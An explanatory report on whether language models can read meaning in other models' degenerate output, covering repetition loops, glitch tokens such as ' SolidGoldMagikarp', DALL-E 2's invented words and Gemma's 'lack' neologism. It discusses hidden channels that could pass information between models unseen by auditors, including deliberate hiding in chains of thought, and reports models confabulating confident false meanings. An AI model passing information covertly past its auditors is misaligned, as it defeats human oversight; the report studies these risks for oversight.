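# Whether one language model can read meaning in another model's degenerate output

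## What degenerate output is and what would count as reading it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write fluent prose. Sometimes they produce degenerate output, which is text that people cannot read as ordinary language. For example, a model may repeat one phrase until it reaches its length limit, insert Thai characters into an English answer, or fill its working notes with seemingly unrelated words.

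Whether another model can read degenerate output matters for oversight. Developers check what a model is doing partly by reading what it writes, especially its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. If a second model can extract information from text that the people checking it take for noise, information can pass between models unobserved. If the second model only invents a meaning, no information passes, but anyone who trusts its account is misled. In this report, the sender is the model that writes a text, the receiver is the model that reads it, and the auditor is the person or system that checks it.

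### Tokens, prediction and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually common words or pieces of them. A tokenizer, a fixed procedure with a fixed vocabulary, cuts text into tokens for the model and turns the model's output tokens back into text. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) uses as an example the opening of an imaginary speech against Julius Caesar, "The current government has repeatedly failed". It splits into six tokens: "The", " current", " government", " has", " repeatedly" and " failed". All but the first include the preceding space.

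The tokens here happen to be whole words, but many tokens are not. Most modern tokenizers start from the smallest units and repeatedly merge neighbouring pairs, in an order learned from a body of text, until no merge applies. The intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found "rastructure" in the vocabulary of one Qwen model, left over from the merges that produce "Infrastructure".

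Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often about 100,000 of them. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For Claude, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the software first removes the least likely tokens to avoid nonsense, then picks randomly from the rest in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

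Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is the *n*th root of 1/*p*, where *p* is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of the *n* tokens in the text. In Norelli and Bronstein's example, the six probabilities were 6.8%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 18%, 0.5% and 11%, which gives a perplexity of roughly 70. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely tokens at each step. That is high for a normal sentence, partly because the sentence is short. Models give low probabilities to the first few tokens of almost any text, so a fair comparison needs texts of equal length. When Norelli and Bronstein compared texts of 85 tokens each, random characters and random English words both had perplexities outside the range of 1,000 real Reddit posts.

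Prose usually has low perplexity and gibberish high perplexity, but loops score very low, because after the tenth repetition of a phrase the eleventh is nearly certain. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had a model continue passages about genetics and counted the six-token stretches in which it gave every token a probability of at least 90%. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the count from 1,337 to 8,787 and made the output more repetitive. They also found stretches that scored as highly surprising on their own but made perfect sense. An auditor who looks only for high perplexity will miss loops and flag some good text.

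### Where degenerate output comes from

Some degenerate output starts in the vocabulary. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on less text, as Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp*, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Models respond erratically to these under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens. One example is the string "fortawesome". With a space in the middle, it leads a model to describe an icon library, which is the relevant answer; without the space, the same model describes a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues had models repeat, spell and count the letters of every token in their vocabularies, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed at least one of these tasks on 17% of its tokens. This is a broad measure, since miscounting a token's letters is enough to fail. Tang and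 colleagues also cite reports of the problem in two newer models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In these cases a person typically types the odd string, and the model produces only the erratic reply.

Repetition loops can occur without such provocation. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, attribute them largely to imperfect learning. Simple arithmetic illustrates their main argument. Suppose that at some step of a proof, the training data moves forward 70% of the time and restates an old fact 30% of the time, and that the model cannot distinguish the correct forward step from four wrong ones. It then splits the 70% evenly among five candidates, giving each 14%, while the restatement keeps its 30%. At temperature zero, the software picks the restatement because it is the most likely option. This returns the text to nearly the same position,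 where the restatement is picked again. Each repetition also makes the next one more likely.

Their measurements fit this. On competition mathematics at low temperature, a small model looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model that generated its training data looped in 4%. Raising the temperature stopped most of the loops, but the small model's answers were still longer than the larger model's. Researchers still disagree about the deeper cause. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two camps, one that blames repetition in the training text and one that blames the copying circuits that the network learns. It notes that nobody had settled the dispute by measuring many independently trained models in the same way.

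Degenerate output can also come from faulty inference, a fault in the system that runs the model. In August 2025 a faulty configuration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Such faults are easy to mistake for something about the model. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 often wrote nonsense phrases and random words before a coherent answer. When the blogger nostalgebraist reran the test through a different hosting company, the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3 (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*). Jose conceded that bad hosting had probably contaminated the R1 findings.

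Some strange reasoning text persists even with a better server. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever preceded a correct final answer. The basic version doesn't reward readable working. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that this kind of training sets no upper limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training on a fixed set of example texts does. The proof shows only that drift can happen. In their experiments, the two models that had to learn something new drifted. Another model hardly drifted, and it could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering.

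What the drifted text is *for* is a separate matter. The blogger 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, lists six possible causes:

- a more efficient private language;
- useless habits that happened to accompany success, so that training reinforced them along with it;
- filler that helps the model out of a rut;
- deliberate hiding;
- aimless drift;
- a collision between two learned routines.

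Degenerate output would contain information if it were a private language or deliberate hiding, but very little if it were a useless habit, which 1a3orn compares to an athlete's lucky socks. 1a3orn doubts deliberate hiding in particular, seeing no mechanism that would produce it when developers leave the chain of thought out of the training signal.

Finally, researchers can construct gibberish that models don't produce on their own. A researcher picks a plain sentence, and a search program adjusts a string of tokens until a model treats the string as equivalent to the sentence. NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025) describes such work by Michael Shieh's group at the National University of Singapore. The strings look random, yet models can answer questions from them. This is good evidence about what models can read, but it provides no evidence about what they write, because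 the researcher chose the message and the search program produced the string.

### Four conditions for a hidden channel

Degenerate text counts as a hidden channel between models only if four conditions hold together:

1. Emission: a model produces the text unprompted, meaning that nobody supplied the string or searched for it.
2. Dependence: the text varies with something the sender knows or is.
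3. Recovery: another model extracts that thing from the text, and does so better than under a control.
4. Concealment: the auditor does not notice.

Some of these can occur without the others. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen open models minimal openings such as "Actually," and let them continue. Loops appeared in 6.8% of the outputs, which is emission. The loops also differed by model family. Qwen models looped in 10.3% of outputs and DeepSeek models in 1.9%, and the GPT-OSS models mostly repeated short scraps of formatting that never appeared in the Llama and DeepSeek loops. This is dependence, because a loop carries some information about which family wrote it. But that information is about what the sender is, and there is no sign that the loops also convey information the sender holds. The researchers also found these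 differences by examining the loops directly.

Concealment is the strangest of the four in this setting. Steganography hides the existence of a message, normally in text that looks innocent, and steganalysis is the detection of such messages. Gibberish looks suspicious, so its best chance of escaping notice is that people dismiss it. Kwon and Zou point out that analysts often discard degenerate text before they study the rest.

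The standard measure of how strongly two things depend on each other is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, a sender might hold one of two messages, "buy" or "sell", with equal odds, so an observer who has seen nothing is uncertain by one bit. If the sender writes one string of gibberish for "buy" and a different string for "sell", the text removes all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information between message and text is one bit. If the sender writes the same string in both cases, or chooses between the strings by tossing a coin, the mutual information is zero, however intricate the strings look. If the sender uses the matching string three times out of four and the wrong one otherwise, an observer who knows the code will be right 75% of the time, but the mutual information is only about 0.19 bits.

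No receiver, however capable, can therefore get more information about the message from a text than the text contains. A text can also have room for more information than it carries. A commenter under 1a3orn's essay noted that a model writing "a firm plan" could have chosen "robust", "sound" or any of five other adjectives, and counted the choice as three bits. Eight equally likely options can carry up to three bits, but how much of that capacity holds a message depends on whether the choice varies with something the sender knows. 1a3orn replied that the adjectives already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to build a second code on top of them. Channel capacity, the greatest rate at which information can pass reliably, builds on the same measure.

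### Why a fluent reading proves nothing

Suppose someone draws forty tokens at random from a vocabulary and asks five different models what the string means. One says it is a damaged server log, and the others say it is a recipe in shorthand, a private joke between programmers, a coded request for help and a poem about distance. Each model explains its reading fluently and cites particular fragments of the string as support. All five are wrong, because the string was random and had no message. If the experimenter had asked only one model, its answer would have looked just like a successful translation.

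If all five had instead said "server log", their agreement would have been stronger evidence that the output meant that, but still very weak. The models learned from much the same text, so they may well interpret the same fragments in the same way whether or not the output means that.

Decoding a text means recovering information from it that depended on the sender. Confabulation means producing a plausible reading that the text does not support. The word comes from neuropsychology. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recounts that patients with certain brain lesions give coherent, confident and false explanations of their own behaviour without intending to lie.

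Models readily make up interpretations. In April 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer, invented the phrase "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", asked Google what it meant, and got an explanation from the AI summary above the search results. The same feature explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as a proverb about deceiving people, according to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*.

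Olsen and Padó (2026) ran a more careful version of this experiment in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*. They took 200 odd sentences from research datasets and had two small models generate contexts in which each sentence would make sense. Human raters scored the sentences before and after reading the context. One model's contexts raised the score 72.7% of the time and the other's 76.4%. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from the bottom of a seven-point scale to a 6 with either model's context. In one context, storms bring objects to life, and in the other, lightning makes the figures in a picture seem to run. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. But if two incompatible stories can both persuade the same readers, a story's persuasiveness doesn't show that the model decoded the sentence.

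Even when a text contains a real message, the plausibility of a reading doesn't show that it is correct. Norelli and Bronstein point out that someone who tries to unlock a hidden text with the wrong key may still get a sensible message, and would have no easy way of knowing it was the wrong one.

### The controls a good test needs

To test recovery, the experimenter must know the sender's message, vary it, and score the receiver against it. A high score can still have explanations other than recovery, and each control rules out one of them.

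Giving the receiver no text shows how much it can guess from the question or from general knowledge. If it picks "buy" correctly 60% of the time both with and without the text, the text contributed nothing. NUS Computing describes how Shieh's group limited such guessing by building questions about made-up people and things, so that no model could answer from memory. Random text with the same number of tokens shows how the receiver responds to meaningless text, and in particular how often it still reports a meaning. Shuffled text keeps the sender's tokens but not their order. A receiver that does equally well on shuffled text is picking up keywords. These may still be real information, but they support a much weaker claim than that the receiver is reading a language. In the Singapore experiments, models did significantly worse on shuffled words with stray symbols added than on the strings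 from the search.

The remaining control is agreement between independent readers, meaning different models that do not see one another's answers. Agreement guards against a single model's quirks, but the five-model case shows that it counts as evidence only when the sender's message is also known.

Sullivan and Koller come close to this standard. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, keeping between none and nine tenths of the text, and had three outside models guess the sender's final answer from what remained. They withheld the original question so that the readers could not solve the problem themselves, and they scored agreement with the sender's answer even when that answer was wrong. For the two models whose language drifted, outside readers followed the chains of thought less well after reinforcement learning than after training on examples. Models that differed only in random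 seed also read one another's drifted text less well than their example-trained counterparts read one another's. All of these models were small, and their drift was mild compared with the worst cases from leading laboratories. A test on shuffled versions of the chains of thought would have been useful, because in arithmetic problems a reader can score well by spotting the last number.

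## DALL-E 2's invented words and a synonym only models share

The best-known claim that a model has its own language concerns DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. A user types a caption, a component called CLIP turns it into a list of numbers, and DALL-E 2 draws an image to match them. It drew objects well, but when a caption called for writing in the picture, it often filled the signs and speech bubbles with strings that only resembled words. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) argued that these strings had meanings.

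### Feeding the captions back

Their method needed only ordinary access to DALL-E 2. They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", copied the gibberish from the resulting picture, and entered pieces of it as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Another run of the farmers prompt yielded "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs or pests in about half the images and mostly other animals in the rest. They also asked for two whales talking about food, and the text from that picture produced seafood.

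They then used the strings as words in a sentence. The bird phrase, followed by "eating" and the bug phrase, produced some images of birds eating bugs. Prompts for the bird phrase in different artistic styles sometimes produced flying insects, so "something that flies" describes the results better than "bird". The sentence test is also weaker than it looks, because "eating" is plain English. Given only that one thing is eating another, an image generator might well draw a bird with an insect.

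Daras and Dimakis acknowledge that much of the gibberish gave random images when they fed it back, and that finding a reliable string took a lot of experimenting. They don't report how many strings they discarded, so nobody can work out how many successes to expect by luck. They also scored results so generously that almost any picture could be made to fit. The farmers were supposed to be discussing vegetables, so a phrase that produces birds should count as a miss, but Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables.

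### What happened when others tried

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, repeated the whale prompt. *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* (Felton, 2022) reports that the first few pictures had no legible text and a later one had "Evve waeles", which Hilton took for nonsense or a corruption of "whales". Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* reports that Hilton also added "3D render" to the bug phrase and got sea creatures and rocks. But Hilton conceded that the bird phrase returned birds every time.

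Joscha Bach (2022), a cognitive scientist, accepted the bird result too, but argued that its connection to DALL-E 2's garbled writing was spurious, since the system produces different "secret words" every time. This counts against a fixed vocabulary, but the writing could still depend on the topic, because the same topic could influence two different strings.

A blogger tested that possibility informally in AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves*. Text from a picture of a message in tea leaves produced images of tea and a stork, but another attempt produced energy drinks and plates of food. Three strings from a picture of marshmallow cereal shapes all produced images of food. Two strings from a list of common mammals produced mostly food, architecture and snails (the original picture had included a snail). The blogger then entered "wltlttf", a garbled string from an unrelated program that invented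 names for paint colours, and it also produced crisp, identifiable images. A clear picture therefore doesn't show that a string had a meaning. The blogger still guessed that the gibberish wasn't random, partly because some of it was visibly a misspelling of the prompt.

Asking a language model to translate the strings did not help. In *Solving the DALL-E2 "gibberish" mystery*, an OpenAI forum user asked GPT-3 whether part of the whale text was phonetic Polish. GPT-3 offered a Polish phrase that means roughly "to weigh and say", which the user connected with the weight of whales. GPT-3 also identified "Evve waeles" as Old English for "ever well", and gave similar answers when the user asked again. GPT-3 was confabulating, and the repeated answers show only that the confabulation was stable.

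Even a phrase that returns birds every time might not mean "bird", because an image generator has to draw something whatever the caption. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Midjourney, another image generator, falls back on a small stock of pictures when it doesn't recognise a caption. Corrupted words, rare names and Tagalog words repeatedly produced variations on ten pictures, and birds were a common motif. If DALL-E 2 behaved similarly, some meaningless strings would reliably give birds. However, the study covered only Midjourney, and a fallback to birds wouldn't explain the strings that gave food. Entering many random strings into DALL-E 2 and counting how many give birds would test this explanation.

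*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) reports a control of this kind on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. Fraser built 200 nonsense words from sounds that English speakers associate with meanings, such as the "cr-" of "crash" and "crush", and compared them with 100 random pronounceable words and 50 strings of consonants. Fraser generated 16 images from each string and scored the string by the share of those images whose closest match in the whole collection came from the same string. The constructed words averaged 0.37, the random words 0.21 and the consonants 0.14.

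Several of the invented words with perfect scores contain real words. "Skogum" produced images of forests, and "skog" is Swedish for forest. One string of consonants also scored perfectly, which Fraser attributes to coincidence. Anyone who had tested only that string would have mistaken it for a secret word. Fraser concludes that three words with perfect scores, "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix", work through sound alone. But Fraser had excluded "crashor" because it contains "crash", and by that rule "crashax" and "broomix" should be excluded too. Recognisable pieces of real words seem to explain most of the successes.

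### Words made from pieces of several languages

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, had already proposed such an explanation for DALL-E 2. In CLIP's tokenizer, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" shares its initial tokens with "Apodidae" and "Ploceidae", the Latin names of two bird families. If CLIP had learned from captions to associate those tokens with birds, DALL-E 2 would draw birds for the phrase without having invented anything. Millière presents this as a possible and perhaps partial cause. The explanation fits Daras and Dimakis's conjecture that CLIP gives the phrase nearly the same numbers as "bird". The phrase would share that property with the gibberish that search programs find.

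Millière then built such words on purpose. *Macaronic* writing mixes languages, and a macaronic prompt joins fragments of words that mean the same thing in different languages. One example is "uccoisegeljaros", which comes from four words for "birds":

| Fragment | Source word | Language |
|---|---|---|
| ucc | uccelli | Italian |
| oise | oiseaux | French |
| gel | Vögel | German |
| jaros | pájaros | Spanish |

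DALL-E 2 drew birds. Each fragment alone is a weak clue ("gel" is also an English word), but all four suggest birds. The fragments don't have to match the tokenizer's. "Voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" use pieces of the same words, cut in different places, and DALL-E 2 drew birds for them too, so an overall resemblance to the real words probably also helps.

Many of these words also worked on DALL-E mini, which despite its name is a separate system with a different design, training data and tokenizer. Both systems learned from captions in several languages, which is enough to explain the overlap without a private code between them. Some words didn't transfer, such as "farpapmaripterling", made from four words for "butterfly", which produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini. "Maripofarterling" produced butterflies in both.

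DALL-E mini also drew houses for "voiscellpajaraux". Millière suggests that it may have drawn French-looking architecture because the whole string looks French. Made-up place names have a similar effect. "Valtorigiano", for example, produces views of an old Italian town. A receiving model can thus respond to a string in a consistent and explicable way and still interpret it incorrectly.

Millière shows sample images but gives no success rates. The hybrid words are still better evidence of decoding than DALL-E 2's captions, because Millière chose each message beforehand and could compare the picture with it. Like the gibberish from search programs, the hybrid words are not evidence about what models write. Their meaning is also not well hidden, since, as Millière notes, someone who knows enough languages should be able to work it out.

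### Teaching Gemma a new word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports the better experiment on a word that a model supplied itself. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, added a token for a new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. They then trained only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, a method they call neologism learning. Each training example had a question, the request "Give me a … answer" with the new word in the gap, and a one-sentence reply. Training adjusted the embedding until the new word made Gemma reply in one sentence. None of the examples stated what the word meant.

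They then asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a pronunciation, and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and six others. The etymology was made up, since the researchers had only just created the word. In a blog post about the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the team recalls hoping for something like "short" or "concise" and at first counting "lack" as a negative result.

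But when the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to questions for Gemma, its mean reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had not been trained on the new token, fell from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe with the same request added, Gemma listed three ingredients and an instruction to repeat, and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave four terse sentences.

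Hewitt and colleagues made this check into a general test, which they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the request with the model's own description of it, and measure whether the description changes behaviour in the same way. The score is the share of the gap closed between the model's normal replies and the training examples:

(score with the description − normal score) ÷ (training score − normal score)

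For sentence counts, the normal score was 42.9 and the training score was 1.2, so "lack" closed 27.1 sentences of the 41.7-sentence gap, or 65%. In the later, more systematic run, Gemma's synonyms for a word with the same training goal included "statement" and "record". "Statement" cut the average to 7.0 sentences, closing 86% of the gap, while "record" left it at 42.8 and closed none. A reader couldn't tell from the English words themselves that one works and the other doesn't. The test can separate decoding from confabulation because its result doesn't depend on how convincing the description is.

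Across seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, the trained words closed 92% of the gap on average. The first synonym closed 25% and the best synonym 39%. The 39% figure overstates how well the method works, because the best synonym was chosen after seeing the scores. The one-sentence concept also raises both synonym averages, and without it the first synonym closed only 15%.

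Every new embedding began as a copy of an existing word's embedding, and some of the failures apparently happened because Gemma described that existing word. For a word trained to make Gemma use "like" as often as possible, the starting word was "single", and Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of these synonyms closed more than 5% of the gap, although the trained word closed all of it.

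Longer descriptions worked much better. The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the answers into an instruction. For comparison, they also gave Gemini Gemma's answers to similar questions without the new word. The resulting instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, which is fairly good evidence that one model can extract usable information from another's odd description of itself.

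However, the score can mislead, because plug-in evaluation only detects differences in behaviour that its measure captures. For wrong answers, the instruction scored 127%, higher than the training examples. It told Gemma to reply with randomly chosen words or strings of characters, while the researchers had generated the training examples by asking for factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers. A string of random characters isn't a correct answer, but the instruction would give a reader a poor idea of what the training examples were like.

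### Whether "lack" has a meaning only models share

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects models the same way as the word it describes, even though the two seem unrelated to a human reader. They note that it shares no word fragments with "laconic" or any other synonym they know of, so Millière's explanation doesn't apply. The blog post adds that explicitly asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone.

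The ordinary meaning of "lack" would probably explain the transfer, though. A lack is an absence, and the other synonyms on Gemma's list, such as "void" and "without", suggest the same idea. "Give me a lack answer" is bad English, but a person trying to make sense of it might well guess that the answer should leave things out. That guess would also produce the terse tone, since it calls for a bare answer and "a single sentence" doesn't. Gemini could then have understood "lack" from its general knowledge of English, without any private association between the models. The failure of "record" also fits this reading, since it suggests that an out-of-place noun isn't enough to shorten a reply and that the noun's meaning matters.

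The effect still transferred between models, since a word from Gemma made Gemini's replies shorter. But the experiment didn't test people, so we don't know whether they would have missed the meaning. A follow-up could ask human readers what "a lack answer" is. If they mostly guessed "a short one", the synonym would not be one that only models share. The follow-up could also try "absence" and "void" in the same request, and it should include models from other developers, because Gemma and Gemini both come from Google and may share associations for that reason.

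## Glitch tokens in models that share a tokenizer

Several models can mishandle the same string because they share a vocabulary. OpenAI built a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 in 2019 and reused it for GPT-3, and other developers adopted it for their own models. Some of its tokens rarely appeared in these models' training data. The most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space. Someone who doesn't know about the shared vocabulary might think that models from different companies have a private understanding of a meaningless string because they all mishandle it.

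### How a username becomes a token

SolidGoldMagikarp is the name of a Reddit account. OpenAI built the vocabulary by running a program over a large sample of web text. In each round, the program joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens and adds the result to the vocabulary. After enough rounds, a name that appears above thousands of posts becomes a single token. According to Willison (2023), another glitch token, " davidjl", probably comes from a Reddit user who made 163,477 posts in a forum for counting upwards. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to just one file of word-game solutions.

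OpenAI then trained the models on different text. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) suggest in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that OpenAI selected this text more carefully and may have left out many of the forum threads, shop databases and game logs that had shaped the vocabulary. The blog post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, " SolidGoldMagikarp" has a count of zero and " petertodd", another username, has a count of 29.

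A token can also be rare even though words containing it are common. The merging program created " practition" as a step toward " practitioner" and " practitioners". The tokenizer almost always merges it into one of those longer tokens, so " practition" appears by itself only in misspellings, odd forms such as "practitioning", and words broken across lines. The same blog post lists a count of 13 for " practition" and 9,942 for " practitioner".

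A glitch token's embedding, which the model uses to read the token, starts as random numbers, and training adjusts it only when the token appears in the text. If the token never appears, the embedding stays where it started, or shrinks if the developer uses weight decay, a common setting that pulls a model's numbers towards zero. The model therefore learns almost nothing about what the token means. It does learn not to write the token, because it scores every token in the vocabulary at every step, and training pushes down the scores of all the wrong ones, which always include a token that never appears.

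### What GPT models did with the tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens by accident while studying how models arrange tokens by meaning. They grouped tokens with similar embeddings and looked up the token nearest the centre of each group, expecting it to be typical. Instead, the same few strings kept turning up, with no connection to the groups.

Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat the strings. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and with most of the others it stopped. A GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions behaved more strangely, replying that it couldn't hear, spelling out unrelated words, or insulting the user ("You're a jerk"). They then tried every token in the vocabulary and found 374 that caused trouble. They classed 133 of these as "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly fragments that the models tended to complete,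 such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) showed three open models three examples of a string being repeated, then gave them a new string to repeat. They used English words and nonsense strings of letters and digits as controls. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary, repeated all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model repeated 18 of the glitch tokens and the largest repeated 43. The nonsense strings look at least as odd as the glitch tokens, but the tokenizer splits them into short, familiar pieces, so the problem is in the token rather than the strangeness of the string.

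Some of the wrong replies still resembled the token. GPT-3 answered "InstoreAndOnline" with words such as "Institute" and "Instruction", and Willison notes that GPT-4 turned " davidjl" into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Other replies had hardly any connection to the token. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of GPT-3's many thousands of replies, to 133 different tokens, contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer", so someone who saw only that fragment would learn very little about which token had prompted it.

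### The character people found in " petertodd"

The token that attracted the most interpretation was " petertodd", which matches the name of a Bitcoin developer. In one test, Watkins changed a polite request to repeat it into a demand to repeat it "immediately!", and GPT-3 spelled out a complaint that nothing is fair in this world of madness. Watkins (2023), in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, then asked many other questions about the token. When asked 250 times which biblical character was closest to it, GPT-3 named Satan 75 times, and the runner-up, Judas Iscariot, 22 times. For Harry Potter the favourite was Voldemort, and for comic books it was Ultron, a villainous AI. The poems that GPT-3 wrote about the token were mostly bleak. Watkins describes a mixture of tyrant, trickster and demon. (None of this tells us anything about the developer.)

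Watkins asked text-davinci-003, a newer GPT-3 model, for 2,000 poems about " petertodd". Only twelve mentioned " petertodd", while 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", another glitch token, often as a moon goddess. Leilan is a character in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, and the text that OpenAI used to build the vocabulary included garbled logs connected with the game.

The petertodd token pushed the model's associations in a consistent direction. Watkins asked text-davinci-003 what you get when you cross petertodd with language, and about 35% of the replies mentioned AI. The share was about 4% when Watkins replaced the name with the invented "petertogg", and 6% with " gmaxwell", a glitch token from another Bitcoin developer's username.

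We should expect consistent replies even from a poorly trained embedding, because it is still a fixed list of numbers and the same model will tend to react to it in the same way, however accidental the numbers are. If the token had a meaning that models shared, different models should have given similar answers, but they didn't. One model answered with Satan and the evil emperor from Star Wars, whereas text-davinci-003 answered with the priest Melchizedek and the robot C-3PO. The most striking lines also come from a selection among a very large number of replies, and Watkins picked this token for further study because one of the replies was so memorable.

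Watkins argued that technical explanations might account for erratic behaviour, but not for this particular kind. Nobody outside OpenAI could check, because OpenAI hadn't published GPT-3's embeddings. One clue is that after an update in February 2023, ChatGPT answered requests for poems about " petertodd" with cheerful doggerel about the Bitcoin developer. Watkins thinks the most likely reason is that the tokenizer now split the string into " pet", "erto" and "dd", and the model could recognise the name from these pieces. If so, the villain depended on the string being a single token.

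### Finding under-trained tokens from a model's weights

Land and Bartolo made the search for glitch tokens a routine procedure that starts from a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. These weights are public for open models. Most models keep separate tables of embeddings for reading and writing. In those models, Land and Bartolo look for reading embeddings that are unusually short, meaning that all their numbers are close to zero.

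Some models, including GPT-2, use one table for both purposes, so a different test is needed. Training pushes all the tokens that are never correct in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo take some tokens that are certainly unused, such as blank entries that developers keep in reserve, and average their embeddings to get a reference *u*. They then compare the embedding *e* of every other token with it:

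cosine distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*| |*u*|)

The distance is 0 if *e* and *u* point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A small distance is a sign that the token appeared rarely or never in the model's training data.

This ranks the tokens but gives no obvious cutoff. Land and Bartolo therefore take the most suspicious 2% and test each token with several repetitive prompts that would make a model repeat a normal token with high probability. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt. On OLMo, whose training data is public, the ranking closely followed how often each token appeared in that data. They also ran the prompts on all of OLMo's testable tokens, and about nine in ten of those confirmed as under-trained were in the top 2%.

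The results for two groups of models show how much depends on the vocabulary and how much on the training text:

| Vocabulary | Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 178 |

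GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 share some under-trained tokens with the GPT-2 models, such as " TheNitrome", which fails in both GPT-2 and Phi-2. But GPT-J and Phi-2 also have many more, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which isn't among the confirmed under-trained tokens in GPT-2. Land and Bartolo think this is probably because the later models' training text differed more from the text used to build the vocabulary. A comparison of GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which have nearly the same vocabulary, supports this explanation. The developers of GPT-NeoX used the same dataset for the vocabulary and the model, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo was trained on different text, and 178 failed. Models with the same vocabulary can therefore share under-trained tokens, but which tokens fail depends on the training text.

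Models from different companies can share glitch tokens. The token " ForCanBeConverted" is under-trained in models from Alibaba, Meta and Stability AI, all of which built on the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4. Land and Bartolo tested OpenAI's closed models with tokens like this one and found that every model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Some models got stuck in repetition, while others produced a wrong string and then failed to distinguish it from the one in the prompt.

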